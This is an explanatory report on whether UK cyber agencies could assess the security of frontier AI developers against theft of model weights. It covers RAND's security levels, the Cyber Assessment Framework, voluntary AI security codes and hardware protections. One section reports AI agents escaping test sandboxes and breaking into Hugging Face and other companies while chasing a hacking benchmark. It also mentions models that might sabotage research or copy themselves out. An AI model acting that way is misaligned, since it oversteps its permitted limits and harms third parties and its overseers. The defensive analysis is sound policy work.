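# Could the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute assess the security of frontier AI developers?

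## The two agencies and the security they would be checking

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the UK on cyber security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), also a UK government body, researches the most capable AI models and their risks. Both have technical staff who work on AI security. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs its own defences against theft, tampering and spying. Whether the NCSC and AISI could check those defences depends partly on technical skill and partly on access and law.

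A developer might tell ministers that a hostile state could not steal its best model. That claim depends on details that no outsider can see, such as who holds the administrator accounts and what an intruder could reach with one stolen laptop. Ministers could read the company's own documents, or a private auditor's report if the company chose to share one. For a second opinion from inside government, they would probably turn to the NCSC and AISI, neither of which is a regulator.

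The NCSC gives guidance to government, businesses and the public, and supports the national response to major cyber incidents, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* (2026). It has also published guidelines for building AI systems securely, which cover supply chains and the control of access to models. It is formally the UK's technical authority on cyber security. That status reflects its expertise, but companies can take its advice without letting it inspect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that holds this kind of information.

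The AI Security Institute (AISI), which took its present name in February 2025, is a research organisation whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models".

AISI is best described as part of the Cabinet Office. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided the functions of its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), among other departments. Responsibility for AISI was to go to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July. In September the Cabinet Office announced a change in AISI's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). However, when AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell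 (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its website at the end of November, the page's footer still placed the institute within DSIT.

### Model weights and the people who want them

A frontier developer's model weights are the thing most worth stealing from it. These are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The trained weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

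Copying a model's weights is far cheaper than training the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To run a stolen model, a thief would need computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The 2024 prices are out of date, but a thief would still avoid the cost of training.

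Someone who steals a model can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) explained in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. The developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what.

States have another motive for breaking into AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the strongest attackers, predicts that models will take over much of the work of AI research. A government could then want such a model to speed up its own programme, or want to keep it from a rival. Stopping a rival would take sabotage more than theft, so even a country that has already caught up has a reason to break in.

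There is good evidence that others want what frontier AI developers have built. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that China-based companies were systematically copying the abilities of American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The companies used distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights, so the warning does not show that anyone has stolen weights.

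According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral that ended up online. This short public record offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

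### RAND's five security levels

Assessors need a scale to check whether a developer is "safe from a hostile state". Most people in the field use the one from the same 2024 RAND work. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, ranging from unpatched software to bribery to military takeover. They then sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined each security level (SL) by the group it should stop.

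| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an elite outside team of permitted attackers, two independent layers of security |
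| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state groups, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

By definition, a system at any of the four lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. An assessor who awarded SL5 would therefore be vouching for a plausible claim, not giving a guarantee.

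RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably need help from the national security community. The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues helps explain why. They consider an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They don't resolve how to vet staff. A private company can interview referees and monitor employees, but that may not be enough against a state that plants or recruits an insider. They suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new law.

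That discussion is mostly about American institutions, so any British equivalent is an inference. The draft also adapts the US rules for buildings that hold the most sensitive intelligence, and in its version the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredits the buildings. A developer could therefore follow that part of the draft exactly without getting an outside opinion.

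There are reasons not to treat RAND's levels as a ready-made test. RAND presented the measures as information for security teams, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same laboratory had reached SL4.

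The scale also covers only part of developer security. RAND limited it to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded tampering, so a company could score well while an intruder quietly altered its model. The scale also omits know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers with a parallel set of five levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is held in people's memories as well as in files, and someone can pass on some of it in a short conversation.

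### Where the developers stand

Public evidence on which security levels developers have reached is poor. In May 2025 Thiergart noted that the levels were not in any public source. Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the same story as putting both below it. The difference matters because protection against organised criminals and insiders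 begins at level 3. On either account, both companies would fall short of the security needed to stop a capable state.

Thiergart's estimate was one well-placed person's impression, and the newspaper's account of the ratings relies on two unnamed people. Still, the estimate and the account roughly agree, and they fit what one developer has said about itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should resist, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies and employees. The list includes state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect model weights from state-level thieves. So the developer in the opening example would be claiming more than Anthropic then did. None of this evidence establishes a rating for Google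 DeepMind.

### Testing the model and testing the company

AISI tests frontier models, and people easily hear this as "AISI tests frontier developers". The two jobs have little in common.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A safeguard test measures whether the model's protections hold when a user tries to get forbidden help from it. Both are model evaluations, and an evaluator can do much of the work by sending prompts to the model and reading its responses. A security assessment instead examines the company's staff accounts, networks, suppliers and buildings. The assessor may review evidence, attack the systems with permission, or do both.

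Tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards do not check the security of the company that developed it. In July 2026, a security start-up called Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Even if OpenAI's models had passed every capability and safeguard test that week, the two accounts would have been just as easy to take over.

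Good results from model evaluations are, if anything, a reason to examine a developer's security more closely. A finding that a model is very capable makes its weights more valuable to a thief. Evaluations may also find that the model's safeguards work, but this holds only while the developer controls the model, because someone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

The distinction matters when interpreting ministers' offers. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered developers AISI's expertise to test their models, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes as "independent evaluation of their AI models".

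### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills without the usual restrictions. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

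SC Magazine UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* explains that the agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a cyber security benchmark that a person had set them. OpenAI later admitted that its models had breached other companies too. On 30 July Anthropic described how its models had broken into companies after getting internet access by mistake during tests.

OpenAI's test showed what its agents could do, but the sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept them in, failed. The sandbox is part of the developer's own security. The break-in was directed outward and was not a theft of model weights, but outsiders have fair reason to ask about the other barriers of a developer that cannot keep its agents inside a test environment. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, and they expect the defences against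 it to overlap substantially with those against hostile states.

The NCSC responded on 4 August, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He added that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough." The UK Defence Journal noted that the agency did not discuss individual cases. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarises a further NCSC statement, on 20 August, which told organisations to limit what AI agents can reach and to keep the ability to shut them down. Both statements gave advice, which is the NCSC's role.

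AISI was more specific about the source of the danger. Its comment in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* was that harm may come from capable agents working in internal research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. If AISI holds this view, it has reason to care about what happens inside a laboratory before release, which an outside evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss.

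By the end of November, independent checking had become an aim of government policy. Burnham told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers manage their risks effectively, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This could include checking developers' security, but Burnham did not say that it does, and he did not name the NCSC or AISI as the checker.

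As of 6 December 2026, the government has published no scheme under which the NCSC or AISI inspects a frontier developer's security. The two agencies share a research programme on protecting model weights, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced in January. Parliamentarians have called for statutory powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would bring data centres and managed IT providers under tougher cyber security rules, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

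## How the Cyber Assessment Framework would measure an AI laboratory

The UK already has a general method for judging how secure an organisation is, the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). The NCSC wrote it mainly for organisations that run essential services such as energy, healthcare and transport, according to Health Business' *Cyber Assessment Framework updated in response to growing threat*. Other private companies use it too, according to *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, guidance from the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office unit that leads on government security. No one has published a CAF assessment of a frontier developer, so the likely result has to be inferred from the framework's text and its use elsewhere.

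### From four objectives to 41 grades

The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, the current version, divides its four objectives into 14 principles and those principles into 41 "contributing outcomes". An assessor grades each outcome.

| Objective | Principles | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain | 9 |
| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Policies and procedures; identity and access control; data security; system security; resilient networks and systems; staff awareness and training | 20 |
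| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring; threat hunting | 7 |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned | 5 |

The principles describe results and leave the method to the organisation. A company has to keep unauthorised people out of its systems, for example, and may do so in any way that works. This suits an AI laboratory, whose computing systems are unusual and change quickly. It also makes the grade depend heavily on the assessor, since grading is, in the NCSC's words, "primarily a matter of expert judgement".

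Each outcome has a table of indicators of good practice to guide that judgement. The indicators are short statements about the organisation, arranged in columns by grade. An outcome is normally graded "achieved" only if every statement in that column is true, and "not achieved" if any statement in that column is true. Many outcomes also have a middle grade, "partially achieved", with its own set of statements.

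The outcome on authenticating users shows the difference between the grades. An organisation can reach "partially achieved" if it requires multifactor authentication for privileged accounts, which can change how a system works, and reviews its list of users at least once a year. For "achieved", it must require multifactor authentication for everyone and review the list every six months. An organisation that gives access to more people than the work needs is normally graded "not achieved", however good its authentication is.

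An assessor can depart from these rules. An organisation that lacks one indicator may still reach "achieved" if another measure serves the same purpose. The NCSC also warns assessors that the indicators are not exhaustive.

### Profiles

Few organisations need the top grade on all 41 outcomes. A profile lists the grades that a group of organisations has to reach, and it may leave some outcomes out. The NCSC suggests setting profiles by the strength of attack that an organisation should withstand, such as "basic capability" or "moderate capability" attacks. But it leaves the choice to whichever body oversees the sector, usually a regulator, and says that it is not its job to mandate what level of security is proportionate.

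The best-documented profiles are Baseline and Enhanced, the two used by GovAssure, the scheme that has checked the government's own critical systems since April 2023. The Government Security Group, the NCSC and the government's digital office developed them. They took the attacks most likely to do serious damage to government, described them using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and worked out which CAF indicators would counter them.

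The Baseline profile is the minimum for every organisation in the scheme. An organisation that meets it might still detect an intruder late, or learn of a sophisticated attack only when someone else reports it. The Enhanced profile is for organisations that face a higher threat, such as those with national security functions or large sets of personal data. The Government Security Group restricts the full profiles to people with an account on its website, so outsiders cannot see which grades each profile requires.

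The Government Security Group's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), a public report template filled with dummy data, shows how grades and targets combine. In the template, a reviewer gives a fictional ministry "partially achieved" for its risk management process, which meets the Baseline target. The ministry meets a principle only if it meets the target for every outcome within it, so missing the target for one of the four system security outcomes means failing that principle. Every page of the template is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which suggests that real reports stay private. A laboratory's report would need at least as much protection, because it would reveal weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

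### What version 4.0 changed

The NCSC released the current version, 4.0, in August 2025. It has 41 outcomes, up from 39. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government, runs a CAF scheme for councils. Its *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* lists four main changes in version 4.0: more on attackers' methods, a new section on secure software, better monitoring and threat hunting, and wider coverage of AI risks.

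The new outcome on attackers is probably the most useful for a frontier developer. Version 3.2 already called for detailed threat analysis, but as part of general risk management. According to the NCSC's record of the changes, *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), an organisation at the top grade must now also understand each step that a "capable and well-resourced threat actor" would take to reach its target, and justify what it does to hinder each one. A laboratory would have to write down how a state might get from one stolen laptop to the model weights, and show what it does to hinder the attack.

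The software outcome covers programs that an organisation writes as well as those it buys. At the top grade, the organisation knows where each component came from and secures the places where its programmers store and test code. Frontier developers write much of the software that trains and runs their models, so an intruder who changed that code could reach the weights without attacking the storage system directly.

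Version 4.0's provisions on AI deal mainly with organisations that use the technology. If an organisation uses "automated decision-making technologies", it should restrict them so that they can't harm the systems its essential functions depend on. For the top grade on secure configuration, it should also understand how these technologies operate and be able to replicate their decisions. A developer with large numbers of AI agents on its network might well miss that grade, because language models often respond differently to the same prompt. None of the 41 outcomes deals specifically with protecting a model's weights.

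The new version has been slow to spread. The GovAssure template of January 2026 still used version 3.2. MHCLG planned to move councils to version 4.0 from September 2026. It said during the year that the NCSC had not yet released that version's profiles.

### A hypothetical assessment of one weight store

Suppose a laboratory keeps the weights of its best model in a single storage system. About 220 employees can read the files, and 12 administrators run the system. The laboratory and the findings about it are invented, but the grading rules are those of CAF 4.0. The assessment follows the five stages set out in the Government Security Group's *GovAssure*, because that scheme has the most detailed public procedure.

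In GovAssure, the organisation first describes its mission and lists its essential services. It then identifies the critical systems that support them and agrees with the Government Security Group which profile each system must meet. The laboratory's managers would probably list "running the model for customers" as the essential function. An assessor worried about theft would want to add "keeping the weights under the company's sole control". This example assumes that the two sides agree on both functions and on a strict profile that requires "achieved" throughout.

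In the self-assessment, the people who know the system grade it and write a statement supporting each grade. In the laboratory, these people would be the storage administrators and the security team. The Government Security Group expects the organisation to train them to give "accurate and honest statements".

Suitable evidence includes policies, procedures, plans and the minutes of meetings. The Government Security Group says that organisations should use evidence that already exists rather than create it for the assessment. The laboratory would hand over its list of authorised readers, personnel records, the design of its encryption and a month of access logs.

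**Independent review.** An outside reviewer compares the statements with the evidence and gives a second set of grades. For six of the outcomes, the result might look like this:

| Outcome | Evidence | Laboratory's grade | Reviewer's grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticating and authorising users | Every user has a hardware security key; managers review the list of readers twice a year | Achieved | Not achieved | 40 of the 220 readers have moved to other projects and no longer need access |
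| Managing privileged users | The 12 administrators use separate accounts with time-limited rights; a second team reviews all their activity | Achieved | Achieved | The evidence supports every indicator |
| Understanding data | A register lists every copy of the weights; a paper describes the effects of an outage or deletion | Achieved | Not achieved | The paper omits the effects of theft, which even the middle grade requires |
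| Protecting stored data | The system encrypts the weights and holds the keys in dedicated hardware | Achieved | Partially achieved | No one has tested the encryption, so the laboratory can't justify its confidence in it |
| Sources and tools for monitoring | Detailed logs record every read of the files and all traffic leaving the network | Achieved | Achieved | The logs would let an investigator trace a theft |
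| Generating alerts | Staff check the logs every morning; alerts use a supplier's standard rules | Partially achieved | Partially achieved | The top grade needs continuous monitoring in near real time |

**Improvement plan.** The reviewer's final report compares the grades with the profile and recommends changes. The laboratory would remove the 40 readers and link the list to its personnel records, so people lose access when they change jobs. It would also write the missing analysis of theft, pay for a test of its encryption and set up alerts that work overnight. It could make most of these changes within weeks.

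The laboratory gave itself the top grade for five outcomes, and the reviewer agreed with two of those grades. The reviewer only had to compare two lists to find the 40 readers who did not need access. The finding would also count against the laboratory under a separate outcome on managing access rights.

A review of documents can't establish whether a skilled intruder would get in. The documents might show that administrators' accounts are well protected, while a forgotten server lets an intruder bypass them. The CAF partly addresses this by requiring third-party tests for its top grade in managing vulnerabilities. The reviewer could read the results, but the CAF doesn't require the reviewer to attack the system.

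### What reviews have found in government

The government's own record is the best evidence that the independent review matters. Before 2023, departments assessed themselves against a set of minimum security measures. The Government Security Group used their answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports this estimate and calls the data behind it "limited and subjective".

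GovAssure, which is more demanding, then replaced it. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical IT systems, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. They found low levels of maturity across departments in several fundamental controls, including asset management, monitoring and response planning. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

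MPs on the Public Accounts Committee noted that the government's cyber resilience was "substantially lower" than the Cabinet Office had expected, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The government's security chief, Devine, conceded to the committee that "we were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment", Computer Weekly reported.

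A frontier developer might score better than a government department. Departments run many ageing systems, and in several of them more than half of the cyber security posts were vacant in 2023–24, whereas frontier developers are younger and can pay far more for staff. But developers could also overstate their security. Departments gave the centre of government too rosy a picture of theirs with no obvious wish to deceive anyone, and a company trying to reassure ministers and investors has a stronger motive.

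GovAssure had a weakness that would also matter at a laboratory. It left out "legacy" systems, meaning outdated ones still in use, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments had at least 228 of these systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them as high risk. The equivalent at a laboratory might be an old research cluster that still holds a copy of the model weights. An assessor would miss the cluster if the company left it out of the scope.

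The other weakness was follow-up. The Government Security Group had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for progress updates, and departments could not confirm that they had the money for all the work. GovAssure had not made the systems secure, but the National Audit Office judged that it gave the government better information than self-reporting had.

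### Interruption and theft

The CAF fits a power company better than an AI laboratory because it is built around essential functions. Under the NCSC's principle on data security, an organisation protects its data from actions that may cause "an adverse impact on essential functions". If criminals lock a hospital's records, doctors can't treat patients, and the hospital's most urgent task is to get the records back. A laboratory's model, by contrast, keeps running after a spy copies its weights, so customers notice nothing, and no recovery plan can retrieve the copy.

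The result therefore depends heavily on the scope. If the imaginary laboratory had listed only "running the model for customers", it could have written that theft would not affect that function. The reviewer would then have had little reason to fail it on understanding its data. Since the organisation writes the opening description in GovAssure, a developer could narrow its own assessment without saying anything false.

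The framework does address secrecy to some extent. The same principle covers information that would help an attacker, and organisations have to consider the "uncontrolled release" of important data. If the right function were in scope, an assessor could use most of the outcomes on access, storage and monitoring unchanged.

Meeting a few of the indicators would even make a laboratory's model weights easier to steal. To reach the top grade for resilient design, an organisation has to mitigate any bandwidth limitations that could affect its essential function. But limited bandwidth can help protect model weights, and RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Weight files are very large, so a slow transfer gives defenders time to notice a theft. The resilience indicators also favour backups at other sites, though each backup of the weights is another copy that could be stolen.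 A good assessor would notice these conflicts and use the freedom the CAF allows, but two good assessors might resolve them differently, which is a problem if ministers want to compare developers.

The CAF also has no outcome for protecting data in a computer's memory, although it has separate outcomes for stored data and data in transit. Chips normally hold a model's weights in readable form while running it, so a laboratory could encrypt its files perfectly and still expose the weights on every machine that serves customers.

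Fast detection also matters more for an AI laboratory. The laboratory in the example checked its logs each morning and earned a middle grade. That might be tolerable for an organisation that can repair the damage after an attack, but a thief who copied the weights at midnight would have finished before anyone checked.

The CAF deals with tampering better than RAND's levels, which leave it out. It covers unauthorised changes to data, and its outcomes on backups and recovery would help a laboratory restore a model that an intruder had altered. It would help less with an incident like OpenAI's in July. An assessor might well have marked OpenAI down for failing to separate its test environment from the internet, but the framework measures harm to an organisation's own essential functions, and most of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

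### The Enhanced profile and RAND's levels

There seems to be no official conversion between CAF profiles and RAND's security levels, but a rough one is possible because both start from the kind of attacker an organisation should withstand. The Enhanced profile looks closest to SL3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees, though this is a guess made without the full profile.

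Some of the CAF's wording supports that guess. Under its outcome on secure design, exploiting any single vulnerability should not let an attacker disrupt the essential function. This resembles RAND's requirement for two independent layers of security at SL3, but the CAF has no equivalent of the extra layers at SL4 and SL5.

The government's own description supports the same conclusion. GovAssure applies to systems at OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's security classifications, and the Government Security Group calls it unsuitable for systems that handle information at SECRET or above. A developer that wants to keep its weights from a hostile state has a problem closer to protecting those SECRET systems. The Government Security Group also explains that Enhanced does not assume that a system "can or should be entirely impenetrable to an advanced state adversary", but this is weaker evidence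 because even SL5 doesn't promise impenetrability.

A stricter profile for AI laboratories would help only to a limited extent, because a profile selects from existing grades and the highest possible result is "achieved" on all 41 outcomes. The NCSC describes that result as "some way beyond the bare minimum" of basic cyber hygiene. One laboratory at SL3 and another at SL5 could both reach it, so ministers could not tell from the grades which of the two could withstand an attack by a state.

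To separate them, someone would have to add to the framework, which the NCSC permits. A sector can have its own interpretation of an outcome and, where that isn't enough, new outcomes and indicators. For model weights, the obvious additions are a limit on how fast data can leave, protection for weights in memory, and stronger checks on insiders, who at a laboratory now include AI agents. The current framework has no outcome devoted to checks on people, though it mentions assessments of trustworthiness by personnel departments. With additions like these, a CAF review could probably give a meaningful verdict at SL3 and perhaps at SL4. At SL5 the verdict would also depend on what the assessors knew about the most capable attackers, and much of that knowledge is secret.

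Somebody would have to write the additions and set the target. The NCSC expects a sector's oversight body to set the target, but no regulator has published a CAF profile for model weights. The NCSC could still draft a voluntary profile with AISI, much as it helped to write the two government profiles. Speed would be a problem, because councils were due to start moving to version 4.0 more than a year after its release, while a frontier developer can replace its best model several times in a year.

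## Security standards and research written for AI systems

The UK has a voluntary cyber security code for AI that could supply some of the requirements missing from the CAF. It also has a research programme on stronger ways to protect weights, and in October 2026 the government promised to support checks of developers' claims about their systems.

### The voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles covering an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They begin with staff training and threat analysis and finish with the disposal of old models and data. The government based the code on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, and 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation supported the plan.

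Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model, and on system operators, who put it to use. Others fall on data custodians, who control the data. A company that trains a model and then uses it internally is both a developer and a system operator. The UK government's consultation document, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, made clear that frontier developers are in scope.

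The code uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The whole code is voluntary, so even a "shall" applies only to a company that has chosen to follow the code. The main provisions relevant to the theft of model weights follow, each with what an assessor could ask of a laboratory.

| Provision | Status in the code | What an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate protection for confidential weights | Requirement | The attackers the laboratory expects, and why its defences suit them |
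| An inventory of assets and their connections | Requirement | A list of every copy of the weights, including copies on old research machines |
| Controls on the interface that customers use | Requirement | How many answers one customer, or a group of linked accounts, can collect in a day |
| Separate environments for development, with minimal access rights | Requirement | Which people and which AI agents can get in |
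| Checks that a model's outputs don't let users reverse engineer it | Recommendation | Results of the laboratory's own attempts |
| Independent security testers | Recommendation | The testers' report |

Some of this goes beyond a general cyber assessment. An assessor working only from the CAF might not ask how much of a model a customer could imitate by collecting its answers. The code also requires developers to assess the risks of giving an AI system permissions on other systems, and to grant only those it needs. That would be a useful starting point for assessing a laboratory that uses many AI agents.

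The code contains little about the weights themselves, though. Its central provision on them is a single sentence requiring that "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. It does not specify which attackers the protections should stop. A laboratory at RAND's SL2 and another at SL4 could both argue that their protections were proportionate, and an assessor would have little basis in the code for disagreeing with either. The government wrote the code as a baseline for every developer, including individuals, so it could not reasonably have required defences against a hostile state.

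The testing provisions also leave a gap. Developers have to test the models they release, and system operators have to test a system before deploying it. A laboratory may not have released or deployed its most valuable model. It would still have to protect that model's weights, but it could skip the security tests without breaching either provision.

### The European standard and the missing certificate

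The government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard. It took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which published a first version in April 2025. That version had 72 items that an organisation could track, according to ETSI (2025). The full European standard, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), followed in December. Its provision on weights is identical to the British one.

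National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, according to the foreword to the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). The British government had promised to update its own code to match. In January the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected the update "soon", but in May the government's web page still showed no change since the code's publication. The delay matters little for model weights, since the standard and the code agree on them.

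More importantly, nobody seems to certify companies against either document. ETSI's companion specification for evaluating AI systems against the standard, TS 104 216, was still in development in January, according to techUK. The government has gone further with its separate code for software security. *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a certification scheme that the government is creating for that code, using an assurance method from the NCSC. A similar scheme for AI would be an obvious next step, but ministers could not tell from a baseline certificate whether a laboratory could keep out state attackers.

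In the meantime, a frontier developer can announce that it follows the code without giving customers a way to check. The code recommends that organisations make sure their outside providers follow it, which gives large customers a reason to ask questions, but few customers could insist on seeing how a frontier developer stores its weights.

A newer ETSI document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026), would be more useful to someone inspecting the computers on which AI runs. It is written for the designers of those computers. For example, it prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine, and an assessor could check that in minutes by trying to log in. It also requires the platform to keep models confidential in storage and in transit. However, several of its strongest protections for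 model weights are only recommendations, and they overlap with what the UK is now researching.

### The joint research programme

DSIT, AISI and the NCSC set up their programme to develop "secure AI infrastructure", meaning the computing environment in which companies build and run advanced models. DSIT lost its functions in July 2026, and its share of the work presumably moved to another department.

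The programme develops protections and ways of testing them, but does not inspect any company. In its call for information of 29 January 2026, the UK government invited developers, chip makers, data centre operators and academics to describe the threats and possible defences in up to five pages. It told them to keep their answers high level and leave out sensitive security details. An inspector would need those details, and without them even a frank reply from a frontier developer would have revealed little about its own defences.

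The call closed on 28 February. The government planned to use the replies to refine its research priorities and to shape pilots that would compare protections "in a controlled environment". It might also publish a short summary. Some respondents published their replies, including the security company HackerOne and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body with an interest in one of the techniques under study. The government's page had no summary by 20 May, and there has been no public sign of a summary or a pilot since.

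Funding for the joint programme is also unclear, because it seems to have no published budget. The Treasury announced a large AI package on 24 October, with £415 million for four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The cyber spending includes £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, but neither is the joint programme.

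The call lists eight possible research areas. The four that would change an assessor's work the most are attestation, confidential computing, controls on copying, and monitoring of the links between chips.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a computer prove what software it is running. As the machine starts up, it takes a fingerprint, called a hash, of each piece of software before running it. Changing even one character of the software would change its hash. A protected chip records the hashes and signs the record with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A remote checker sends a random number to be included in the signed record, so that the machine can't reuse an old one. The checker then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

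The government wants this evidence to cover the whole system, from the hardware and its built-in software up to the model weights and the components of AI agents. It is also interested in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a design behaves as intended.

An assessor today would probably read the laboratory's configuration policy and then check a sample of machines. Suppose a laboratory runs its model on 4,000 servers, 40 of which have an old, insecure version of some software. An assessor who picks 20 servers at random has about an 82% chance of missing all 40. With attestation, the assessor could collect a signed record from each server, find the 40, and repeat the check the following week without visiting.

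This would not reveal a machine that the laboratory left off its list, such as the forgotten research cluster. A matching hash also does not mean that the approved software is free of flaws, and an intruder who exploits a flaw after the machine has started may leave the hashes unchanged. The assessor would also have to find out who can change the list of approved values, because an engineer who could change it alone could make a tampered machine pass the check.

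ETSI's platform specification already requires a secure start-up process, but it mentions remote attestation only in an example of how to provide one.

### Confidential computing

An administrator who controls a computer can usually read a model's weights in its memory while the model is running. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the weights during this time. The processor sets aside an area of memory that other software can't read, including the operating system that the administrator controls. The weights' owner can withhold the decryption key until attestation shows that this area is genuine.

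Commercial processors already offer versions of this. It is harder for AI because most AI computation happens on separate chips called accelerators, so the protection has to cover those chips and their connection to the main processor. ETSI's specification requires isolated environments for processing models but only recommends protecting that connection.

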